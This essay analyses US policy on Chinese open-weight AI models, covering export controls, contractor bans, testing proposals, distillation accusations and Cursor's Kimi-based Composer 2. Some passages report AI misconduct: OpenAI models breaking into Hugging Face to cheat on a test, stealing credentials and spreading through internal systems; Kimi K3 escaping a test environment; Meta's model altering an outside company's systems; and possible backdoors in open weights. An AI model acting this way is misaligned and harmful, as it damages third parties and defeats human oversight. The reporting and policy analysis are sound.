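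Tom Cotton (2026), the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 29 July, two days after Moonshot released K3's weights. He asked for strict export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, support for American open models, and wider bans on Chinese models in government work. The Pentagon already barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and Cotton wanted to extend that ban to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government.

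His most worrying example was Cursor. He wrote that its coding agent is based on Kimi and that large defence contractors use its tools to build software for the Department of War. He feared that open weights might contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone who knows the trigger can set off, and that audits give only "limited assurances" against them.

Cotton also expected a contractor ban to send a "demand signal" for American alternatives. This is plausible, since a company that works for both the government and private customers might drop Chinese models altogether to avoid maintaining two sets of tools.

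But he did not ask Lutnick to stop Airbnb or DoorDash from using Chinese models. He accepted that price may matter more than capability for many commercial uses, and he wanted American developers to compete for that business. His position is close to the one the House committees took in November and far less restrictive than a general ban.

### The bans that already exist

Congress put the main ban in the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 (text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). The law gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, from its systems. It also forbids contractors to use that AI on Pentagon contracts. The defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, testing and counter-terrorism.

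The law is much less strict on other Chinese developers. It required the secretary only to "consider" guidance against AI from Chinese companies that he judges a risk to national security. If he issues the guidance, contractors must also follow it. Cotton's request suggests that the secretary had not issued such guidance for Chinese models in general by late July.

The law firm Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) reads the ban more broadly, as covering AI from any company based in China. In the text of the law, however, that wider category matters only once the secretary acts. A programmer at a defence contractor who used Cursor's Composer 2 would not have broken the automatic ban, because the base model came from Moonshot. Cotton wanted to close this gap.

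Freshfields also warns that subcontractors and suppliers should expect to certify that they comply, and that a false certification could expose them to a lawsuit for defrauding the government. Contractors would need vendors to name the models in their tools, so even a ban requires some disclosure between companies.

Another restriction applies to Chinese companies rather than their models. In June 2026, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies grew to 188 firms, including Alibaba and Baidu, and a ban on direct contracts with them took effect on 30 June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denied any military ties and threatened legal action. The listing stops the Pentagon from buying from Alibaba, but a contractor can download Alibaba's Qwen models for free without signing a contract with the company.

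Some other federal agencies have blocked DeepSeek on their own systems, according to Cotton. These measures leave gaps even within the government. In September, Reuters found a federal website using an Alibaba model. The measures also don't cover private companies such as Airbnb, which uses a Chinese model to answer guests.

### Bills in Congress

In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a bill much closer to a general ban. It would prohibit imports of AI technology developed or produced in China and exports of AI technology to China. The import ban would presumably cover an American company that downloaded Qwen, even if it never sent Alibaba any data. As of 3 August 2026, the bill had not advanced beyond its introduction, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Nor had a bill from Senator Bill Cassidy that would stop federal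 contractors from using certain AI applications from countries of concern.

The *No Adversarial AI Act*, which John Moolenaar introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2025, deals only with the federal government. A council that handles security risks in federal purchasing would list AI produced by foreign adversaries, and the White House budget office would publish the list. Agency heads would then "review and consider" removing the listed products, with exceptions for research, testing, counter-terrorism and critical functions.

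Moolenaar stated the aim more forcefully, saying that government systems "cannot be powered by tools built to serve authoritarian interests" (The Washington Times, 2025). But his bill is weaker than the Pentagon's existing ban on DeepSeek, because it would let an agency keep a Chinese model after considering its removal.

The public list might matter more than the instruction to agencies. A bank could check it before approving a new tool, though the bill would not require the bank to do anything. But the drafting leaves some doubt about whether the list would include AI from private developers such as DeepSeek. The bill tells the council to list AI produced "by a foreign adversary", which it defines as a country, and it has a separate, wider definition for companies based there. Moolenaar surely meant to include private developers.

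Republican Rick Scott and Democrat Gary Peters supported the bill in the Senate. PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* lists it as still in committee there. The House version went to the Oversight Committee.

### Testing first

The August essay in Just Security, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, would go further than Cotton, because its restrictions could reach ordinary commercial uses. The essay argues that nobody can draw a stable line between ordinary and sensitive uses, since code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. If that is right, a rule for federal contractors alone will miss some of the code it is supposed to protect them from.

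The author still thinks an immediate ban would fail. Nobody can recall weights that companies have already downloaded. A ban without published evidence would also seem arbitrary to American businesses and allied governments, and this would help those who say there is nothing to worry about.

The second reason is stronger. A year of testing will not make the weights easier to recall, and more companies will have downloaded them by then. A later restriction could work better only if it had more evidence to support it or a more practical target, and the essay proposes both.

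The proposal's first step is for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to test Chinese models regularly, often with allied governments, and publish the results. The author estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing programme. The tests would check how easily an attacker can take over a model through instructions hidden in a document, whether the model contains backdoors, and how closely its answers follow Beijing's political line.

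Next, CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would work with American developers to decide what counts as a pass. NIST can't make its standards binding, but the author expects cloud companies and large customers to adopt them first and federal buyers to follow. Something similar happened with NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive but unclassified information, which defence contractors must now follow under their contracts.

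Restrictions would come last and apply mainly to cloud hosts, coding platforms and vendors of business software. The Commerce Department could use its ICTS rules to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese servers. It could name particular developers, as it named the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024, or define a class of products, as it did with Chinese connected vehicles in 2025. If it defined a class, the test results would help it decide which models and uses to restrict.

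If a version of Qwen failed, Amazon would have to stop offering it, and any customer renting it there would have to choose another model. The department could enforce this fairly easily because there are few large hosts. A company that runs Qwen on its own machines, as Thomson Reuters does, would be much harder to police. But Thomson Reuters has retrained its version, and the retrained model might pass. An outright ban on Chinese models would apply regardless of the retraining.

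In principle, the same standards would apply to American models. But the author already predicts that "no Chinese model would come close" to passing, and a Chinese developer could reasonably suspect Washington of writing the test to get that result. Publication would offer some protection, because if outside researchers repeated the tests and a Chinese model did well, officials would struggle to defend restricting it.

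The Kaspersky example doesn't fit this sequence very well. The Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's software, regardless of how well it performed, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. If Chinese law is enough reason to ban Moonshot's models, no test result could exempt them.

### The accusation against Moonshot

Besides security, another motive for restrictions is the claim by American officials and AI companies that Chinese developers built their models by distilling American ones without permission. According to The Next Web, distillation requires only a model's answers to thousands or millions of carefully constructed queries, and its legal status is unsettled.

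In a letter to the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused China of "appropriating and repackaging American innovation", PBS reported. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of campaigns to "illicitly extract" the capabilities of its model Claude. It accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but objected to competitors using it to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently.

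In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of running industrial-scale campaigns to copy US AI models. The administration promised to encourage developers to share information, to help them detect unauthorised copying and to look for ways to hold the copiers accountable, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called the claims groundless.

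That same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill from Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. A draft described in Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) would have the government identify those in China and Russia who copy AI models and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them. Like the memo, it targeted the copiers, not American companies using their models.

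In July, Kratsios made a much more specific accusation, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. He said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3 and had obtained advanced chips both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called distillation by Chinese companies "unacceptable" and said "we have the ability to sanction them."

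Moonshot denies distilling K3 from any other model and credits its own innovations. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also doubted the claim about Fable 5. Just Security's other essay, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, quotes his argument that, given the dates, Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". A developer has to collect another model's answers before it finishes training its own, so if Fable 5 became available late in K3's development, Moonshot had little time to learn from it.

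Lambert's argument is a good reply to Kratsios, but Moonshot could still have distilled older American models. The laboratories' February accusations can't establish whether K3 was built that way, because it came out five months later.

Outsiders will struggle to check either side's account. Anthropic and OpenAI can see the requests their own servers receive, so they probably have the best evidence, but they also compete with the companies they accuse. Finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests is hard even for them. Kyle Chan of Brookings compared it to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" in the Associated Press story that PBS published. On the public evidence, it is plausible that Moonshot learned something from American models, but the specific claim about Fable 5 looks weak.

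### From copying to restrictions on users

Even if the accusation that Moonshot copied from Anthropic is entirely true, and DoorDash uses K3 to review its code, the copying would have wronged Anthropic without making DoorDash any less safe. If Moonshot had produced exactly the same weights with Anthropic's permission, the model would catch and miss the same bugs, and any backdoor would be equally dangerous. At most, the copying might lead DoorDash to trust Moonshot less on other matters, such as what it had put into the weights.

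Supporters of restrictions can answer that companies shouldn't reward the copying by using the result, just as someone who buys a stolen bicycle has to return it even if it works well. Companies that use Chinese models don't always pay the developers. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees they had never paid a Chinese developer. But widespread use improves Moonshot's reputation, and K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to reach an agreement with Moonshot.

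The harm to Anthropic is easier to see. DoorDash replaced an all-Anthropic system with one that gives some of the work to Kimi K2.6. Kratsios' accusation was about K3, not K2.6, but if a company made the same switch to a model copied from Claude, Anthropic would lose business to a copy of its own work. This is a serious argument for restricting users, whether or not the models endanger them.

The argument about copying depends on proof against a particular developer. Evidence against Moonshot would not justify banning the models of a Chinese company that had copied nobody, and an American company that copied Claude would deserve the same treatment as Moonshot. Even if US security agencies were right about all six companies they accused in September, that would support listing those companies rather than making a rule about every Chinese model.

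Anthropic opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wants policies to prevent distillation by companies in authoritarian states that are trying to overtake the United States. *Regulate, Don't Ban* warns that officials would use this approach to ban Chinese models on unproven allegations. It says a company with a complaint should go to the International Trade Commission, which can keep products that infringe intellectual property out of the American market. The essay doesn't explain how the commission would block a file that anyone can download, but Anthropic would at least have to prove its case there.

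David Sacks believes the distillation accusation but opposes restrictions. As Trump's AI adviser in 2025, he said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and in July 2026 he was still defending open-source models.

Even *Test, Standardize, Restrict* calls action against the developers the "most durable" approach. It recommends tighter chip controls, closer cooperation among American laboratories and sanctions on companies that improperly distil those laboratories' models. Chip controls would make Moonshot's next model harder to build but leave DoorDash free to use the weights it already has. A ban on use would make DoorDash pay for a replacement but wouldn't reduce Moonshot's revenue, since DoorDash has never paid it.

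## The case against rules based on Chinese origin

Most American opponents of restrictions made their case in late July 2026, when reports suggested that the administration might ban Chinese models. A White House official called those reports "baseless speculation" and said a blanket ban had not been seriously discussed, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The opponents were arguing against a much harsher measure than the one Reuters described in November, and some of their arguments are much weaker against a notice on a website.

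### The letters of July

Startups wrote first, on 22 July, when the newly formed Little Tech Association sent letters to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief. The Next Web counted nearly 200 startups backing the letters. *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026) gives the number as more than 200 startups and investors, and calls the group the Little Tech Alliance. The most exact figure comes from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, which counts the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies.

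Their letter called a loss of access "a tax on intelligence", because American startups would pay more while foreign competitors could still choose from every model in the world. It cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. That figure covers all open-weight models, so it doesn't show how many startups rely on Chinese ones.

Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle and a member of the association, predicted that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die". This is probably too strong, because a startup that could afford other models might, like DoorDash, be able to move most of its uses to them quickly. Some startups could not, but nobody has published an estimate of how many.

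Larger companies signed a separate letter, dated 24 July. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter and lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face and Y Combinator, which had also signed the startups' letter. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

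News reports give different totals because the list kept growing. PPC Land reported 77 organisations on 27 July, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 on 2 August. A day later the total had passed 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By then the list included Amazon, SpaceX and DoorDash, but not Anthropic or Airbnb.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* treats the two letters as one. It describes 179 companies, later joined by OpenAI and Google, asking for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide". Those words are not in the 24 July letter, so they presumably come from the startups' letter.

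The 24 July letter does not mention China. It recommends that the government give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying. It also concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

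Leaving China out probably made the letter easier to sign. Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI publish open models that compete with Qwen and Kimi, and they might gain customers if Washington banned the Chinese ones. The letter let them defend open weights in general without saying whether Chinese models deserve the same protection. Some signatories went further in public. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said a ban would "create an awful precedent" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

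### Competition and commercial interests

David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, is mainly worried about competition. He accused the closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. Axios reported that he called those laboratories "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue". If Qwen and Kimi disappeared from the American market, OpenAI and Anthropic would have less reason to keep their prices down.

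Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this "has never been my goal". So he and Sacks agree about what a ban would do to the market but disagree about Anthropic's motives. Those motives matter less than they might seem to, because a ban would raise DoorDash's bills whether or not anyone had lobbied for it. Higher bills don't settle the matter, though, because if Kimi really did endanger DoorDash's code, the company might have to pay more for something safer.

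The accusation is also harder to make against OpenAI because it signed the letter. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". But *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, argues that backing the letter in public while pursuing the opposite in private "costs OpenAI very little". That would fit the anonymous claim in Axios that closed laboratories or their allies regularly propose bans, though the source did not name the laboratories.

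Foundation Capital also wrote that "everyone in this fight is self-interested", and it is hard to find an exception. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Forlini explained that OpenAI and Anthropic are big Nvidia customers but have begun looking for alternatives, including their own chips, which could make companies running open models more important to Nvidia. Baseten and Fireworks make money by hosting models, and cheap Chinese ones have helped their business. Those models have also helped OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different models and which the payments company Stripe was in talks to buy for $10 billion, Weber and Renbarger reported. Replit buys models to build its products and would like them to cost less.

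OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so cheap rivals threatened their profits just as both companies were preparing to list their shares. But OpenAI also had a reason to dislike a ban, because a government that could ban Kimi might find it easier to delay American models too. In June, the administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market over security concerns, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before releasing its next model.

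Foundation Capital argues that most signatories at least want the same things as their customers, such as lower prices and the freedom to switch suppliers. That is fair on price, but companies that earn money by hosting Qwen and companies that lose customers to it are both poor judges of whether it is dangerous.

### What Anthropic asked for

Amodei answered the accusations on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

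His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. The most dangerous model might be one that its developers train in secret and give only to the Chinese army, and Airbnb's use of Qwen doesn't affect that risk.

He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may increase this danger, since nobody can recall them or easily monitor their use. But banning American businesses from using the models would not help, because the attackers are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

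This is a good argument against using a ban to stop attackers, but it doesn't address Senator Tom Cotton's worry about the businesses themselves. If Kimi contained a backdoor, DoorDash could be harmed even if no one there meant any harm.

Instead of a ban, Amodei wants the government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says the testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

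Nathan Lambert, the researcher who doubted the claim that Moonshot had copied Fable 5, wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects AI, that in its demand about distillation Anthropic was effectively asking for "the wholesale banning of pretty much all the Chinese open weight models". He reasons that products built on open models depend on those models continuing to improve. Interconnects AI also signed the 24 July letter.

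That overstates what would happen at first, since DoorDash could keep running the version of Kimi it already has. But if sanctions outlawed the agreements that K3's licence requires of large hosts, an American host might have to drop K3 even without a ban on the model. In his post, Amodei calls only for "policy interventions to deter this behavior", so it is unclear whether he would accept that result.

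### The same rules for every country

JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council argues that the government should regulate "conduct, not code". Officials could prosecute people who use fake accounts to extract a model's answers, enforce trade-secret law, and restrict access to chips. Federal agencies could also decline to buy Chinese models, but private companies could still run models whose weights anyone can download.

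He asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model running on an American company's own servers, one that a US startup had improved, or a modified version hosted in Europe. He also compares the present alarm to earlier ones. In 2000, Microsoft's chief executive said the free operating system Linux had "the characteristics of communism". Microsoft has since changed its mind about open software, and Willison credits it with shepherding the 24 July letter. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, so he has a stake in the issue.

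The Linux comparison is a good reply to people who distrust free software in general. It is a weaker reply to the House chairmen, who object that Alibaba and Moonshot answer to the Chinese government. Punishing conduct also works better for distillation than for backdoors, because a company that discovers a backdoor through an attack has already been harmed.

*Regulate, Don't Ban* instead proposes that every sufficiently capable model, whatever its origin, pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control before entering the American market. Regulators could withdraw a model later if they found a new flaw. The essay mentions several possible testers, including an industry body under government supervision, as suggested by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the long run, it favors a neutral international agency.

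Beijing would have trouble calling this unfair, because it already makes developers submit their models to its internet regulator before offering them to the Chinese public. But that review enforces political controls on content, so it is a precedent for screening models but not for the kind of test the essay proposes.

Two recent accidents give some support to applying the same rules to models from every country. Tech Policy Press reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers. It also reported that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered an outside company's systems during a test. A rule aimed only at Chinese models would not have covered the Meta accident, which was the more harmful.

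But a Chinese model could pass all three kinds of test and still worry supporters of restrictions, because it could repeat Beijing's political line or leave American companies dependent on Moonshot for the next version. The broader tests in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would cover the political slant but not the dependence.

Testing would also be a much heavier burden than disclosure, and opponents of a ban are divided over it. Sacks dismissed a regulatory agency as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he said it would create long waits for approval and put American developers at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. The voluntary framework that the White House finalised in August is closer to his view.

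### The Hugging Face break-in

Opponents of a ban most like to cite a July attack in which an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI later confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack while trying to cheat on a test.

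The security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, many containing real attack commands, to work out what had happened. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent this material to leading commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

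Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He has a business interest in saying so, because Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from his platform over the past year, more than any other country's (The Next Web, *American models broke into Hugging Face*).

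Sacks took the episode as evidence that American companies should loosen their guardrails, but Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

The break-in is good evidence for having a capable open model at hand, but it doesn't show that the model has to be Chinese. Hugging Face did not say whether it had tried an American open model, or whether one would have worked. Providers of closed models could also loosen restrictions for verified security teams. Until one of those options is good enough, a ban on Chinese models could slow a company's response to an attack.

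One successful defence also does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. The 24 July letter argues that they broaden defence, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He fears, for example, that a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccination campaign takes years.

### What remains against disclosure

Neither Hugging Face nor the groups behind the July letters appear to have responded publicly to the disclosure plan by early December. The only outright objection in the Reuters story came from the Chinese embassy, which complained about politicising trade. China's Commerce Ministry had already threatened countermeasures in July over the distillation allegations, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). The embassy's complaint applies to disclosure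 because the notice would single out Chinese products even if Americans could still use them. But Beijing screens foreign models itself and wants its own companies' models to spread abroad.

The startups' argument about access mostly does not apply to a disclosure rule. A company could post the notice and keep running Qwen at the same cost, so the hundreds of companies Doshi described would not go out of business overnight. Harry Godfrey, the Little Tech Association's executive director, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer", meaning the lightest measure that addresses real security concerns without raising costs or blocking access. Disclosure might well meet that standard if officials could identify the security concern it addresses.

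The Hugging Face example is an even weaker argument against the plan, because the company publicly disclosed its use of GLM 5.2 within days of the attack, before anyone required it to. A rule could still cause problems if it made companies name their security tools in advance, because attackers could read the list too.

The effect on competition is a more serious problem, because companies might drop Chinese models without being told to. One of Axios' sources said in July that even measures short of a ban would have a "chilling effect" on American companies that rely on Chinese models. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, expected the government to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for users of these models through informal agency guidance. Sacks called this "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" and "completely unacceptable".

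A clearly worded disclosure rule would create less uncertainty than vague threats from several agencies. But a startup might reasonably take it as a warning of tougher rules and choose a more expensive American model to be safe. Airbnb could probably survive some bad publicity, while a small company selling software to banks might lose its main customer. The closed laboratories would then gain some of the business that a ban would have given them.

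The argument for treating countries alike applies to disclosure almost as strongly as to a ban. A website notice that mentions only Chinese models implies that American ones need no explanation, whatever their test results. Schnapper-Casteras's question about a Chinese model improved by an American startup also applies, since the startup would need to know whether to post the notice.

The government could answer much of this objection by making companies name all the main models they use. Airbnb would then list models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together, and a guest worried about any of them could look it up. Companies might still object to the paperwork, or argue that the First Amendment protects them from having to post anything. But the plan is meant to pressure companies to stop using Chinese models, and a full list would put far less pressure on Airbnb to drop Qwen.

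## What counts as using a Chinese model

On the day Reuters reported the disclosure plan, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert asked what would make a model Chinese, and whether distillation from a Chinese model, continued pretraining, or synthetic data would be enough. The plan as Reuters described it included no definition.

In continued pretraining, a developer builds a new model by further training a finished model's weights on large amounts of text. Synthetic data is training text written by a model. Distillation originally had a narrower meaning: training a student model to match the probabilities its teacher gave to each possible output. But Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that today's distillation is better described as synthetic data.

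He was asking about both the weights a model starts from and the text it is trained on. A rule that ignores both could leave out Airbnb, the only company Reuters' sources named, while counting both could bring in an American model whose developer has never downloaded anything from China.

### Three possible definitions

The simplest definition is based on the country of the company that developed the model. Congress has mostly described Chinese models this way. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) describes an investigation into "PRC-developed" models, including open-weight and API-accessible systems from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. A company's lawyers could apply this definition in a few minutes if nobody had changed the model.

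But many companies do change them. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, and Bot Mutiny reported that the version that summarises support cases is fine-tuned, which means someone trained it further for a particular job. If the developer is whoever trained the model last, that version may now count as American. A company that wanted to avoid the notice could then download Qwen, give it a few hours of cheap extra training and truthfully say it had developed the result.

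A definition based on inherited weights would close this loophole. A model would count as Chinese if it was built from a Chinese company's weights, however much it was trained afterwards. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), a computer science paper, uses a similar definition, in which a derived model is one made by processing another model, such as by further training or by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A model trained independently from scratch is not derived.

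This also fits the House chairmen's worry about renamed models appearing in other products, each "carrying the original model's training and behavior", according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

The broadest definition would add any model that was trained on a Chinese model's output, even if it was not built from that model's weights. The table shows how all three definitions apply to six cases, assuming that the "developer" is the company that trained the final version.

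| Case | Developer's country | Inherited weights | Any training influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company sends requests for Qwen to Alibaba's own servers | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
| A company rents unmodified Qwen from an American host | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
| Anysphere sells Composer 2, which it trained further from a Kimi model | Not Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
| An American developer trains its own model partly on a Chinese model's answers | Not Chinese | Not Chinese | Chinese |
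| A hospital buys scheduling software with unmodified Qwen inside | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
| DoorDash reviews its own code with unmodified Kimi K2.6 | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |

The definitions differ on only two cases, Composer 2 and the American model that learned from Chinese answers. They treat the first two cases alike, although Alibaba receives the customer's data in only one of them. A government that cared mostly about data would need to ask where the model runs and who runs it, and none of these definitions covers either point.

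### Learning from Chinese answers

The broadest definition would be very hard to apply, because developers train on one another's output all the time. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert calls distillation "an industry standard" and says smaller companies use it extensively to make specialised or smaller models. Chinese open-weight models are attractive to distil from, and Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today* that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify and experiment with them.

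*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues that when Chinese laboratories learn a new capability from the leading Western models, Western companies building open models have to reproduce it independently or wait to learn it from the Chinese models.

Public datasets make the influence harder to trace. Lambert notes that Olmo 3, an open model from the American institute Ai2, used material from OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning examples. To classify Olmo 3, an official would have to find out which models generated the examples, and perhaps which other models' output was used to train those models. Many smaller developers that reuse such a collection probably never check. Web pages collected for training must also contain some text from Chinese models, so a rule with no minimum amount might cover almost every new model.

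The definition is also awkward for Washington. American officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models. If the accusations are true, and training on a model's answers gives the new model the same nationality, then some Chinese models also count as American.

The rule could identify Chinese influence without giving each model a single nationality. But customers would learn very little from a notice that covered both Qwen and an American model trained on a few thousand of Qwen's answers, and companies would have no reason to switch from one to the other.

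### Who counts as a user

The models in the hospital and DoorDash examples are Chinese under all three definitions, but it is hard to say whether either organization is "using" one. The hospital may not know that its scheduling software contains a Chinese model, and DoorDash's customers never deal with the code-review system.

Reuters did not report whether the plan would cover internal systems. Only the summary line in The Jerusalem Post suggests that officials had DoorDash in mind. If they did, they probably meant to include internal systems, because the only use of a Chinese model that DoorDash's co-founder had described in public was internal.

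In the supplier case, it is unclear who should post the notice. The software company knows, or can find out, what is in its product, but the hospital is the one that deals with patients. If the rule applied only to the software company, the notice would go on a website patients have no reason to visit. If it applied only to the hospital, it would depend on suppliers being honest. Officials could require the supplier to tell the hospital and the hospital to tell the public, but the hospital would then have to ask whether every piece of software it buys uses a Chinese model, including its spam filter.

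Officials would also have to decide how much use requires disclosure. One possible cut-off comes from DoorDash, which told the House committees only about models that had cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. This would exclude small experiments, but also a cheap model that read sensitive documents, so it measures dependence better than risk.

### How Composer 2's origins came out

Anysphere released Composer 2 in March 2026 and said it was about as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models but far cheaper, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). The launch material presented it as Cursor's own new model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reported that the material did not name a base model.

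A developer who posts as Fynn then intercepted the requests Cursor was sending to the model. They contained an internal name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The first part pointed to Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model, and "rl" to reinforcement learning, training that scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. "So composer 2 is just Kimi K2.5 with RL," Fynn wrote on X, adding that Cursor should at least have renamed it. The post had 2.6 million views, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 too.

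Within hours, Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the connection. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, he said that about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the launch post "a miss" and promised to be clearer about where future models came from.

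The Kimi account of Moonshot, the Chinese developer, said Cursor was using the model through an authorised commercial partnership arranged by the hosting company Fireworks AI. It appears that Moonshot knew Cursor was using its model and that Cursor had kept the model's origin from its customers.

This time, Cursor named the base model at launch. When it announced Composer 2.5 on 18 May, it identified Kimi K2.5 and said the new model used "the same open-source checkpoint" (a saved copy of a model's weights) as Composer 2, according to Digital Applied (2026). The House committees had already written to Anysphere by then, so the company may have been responding to political pressure as well as keeping Sanger's promise.

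Fynn and Robinson largely agreed on the facts. Fynn's "just" suggests that the reinforcement learning was a small addition, while Robinson's figure means Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot had used on the base model. That could support a compromise in which a model stops counting as Chinese once an American company has done most of the training. American customs officials apply a similar test to imported goods, asking where a product last underwent a "substantial transformation". Thomson Reuters, which says it "substantially retrained" Qwen, would have a decent argument under such a test.

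However, computing is a poor measure of the change. A developer can use a lot of it to make a model slightly better at one task, and nobody knows how much of Composer 2's general knowledge of language and code came from Kimi. If Moonshot had hidden a backdoor in the base model, the share of computing would not show whether Cursor's training had removed it. A company that wanted to avoid the notice could also keep training until it passed the threshold.

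A simpler solution is for the notice to state how the model was made. "Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5" is accurate whether or not a reader considers the result Chinese. Companies would still need a rule about which models to list, and inherited weights would be the best basis for it, because a company usually knows which file it started from. That standard would cover a great many models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reported more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face alone. That figure excludes models that companies keep private, and no central source fully tracks where open models end up, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

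### Testing where a model came from

Fynn found the Kimi name because Cursor had left it in the requests. If Cursor had renamed the model, an outsider would have needed to compare the models directly.

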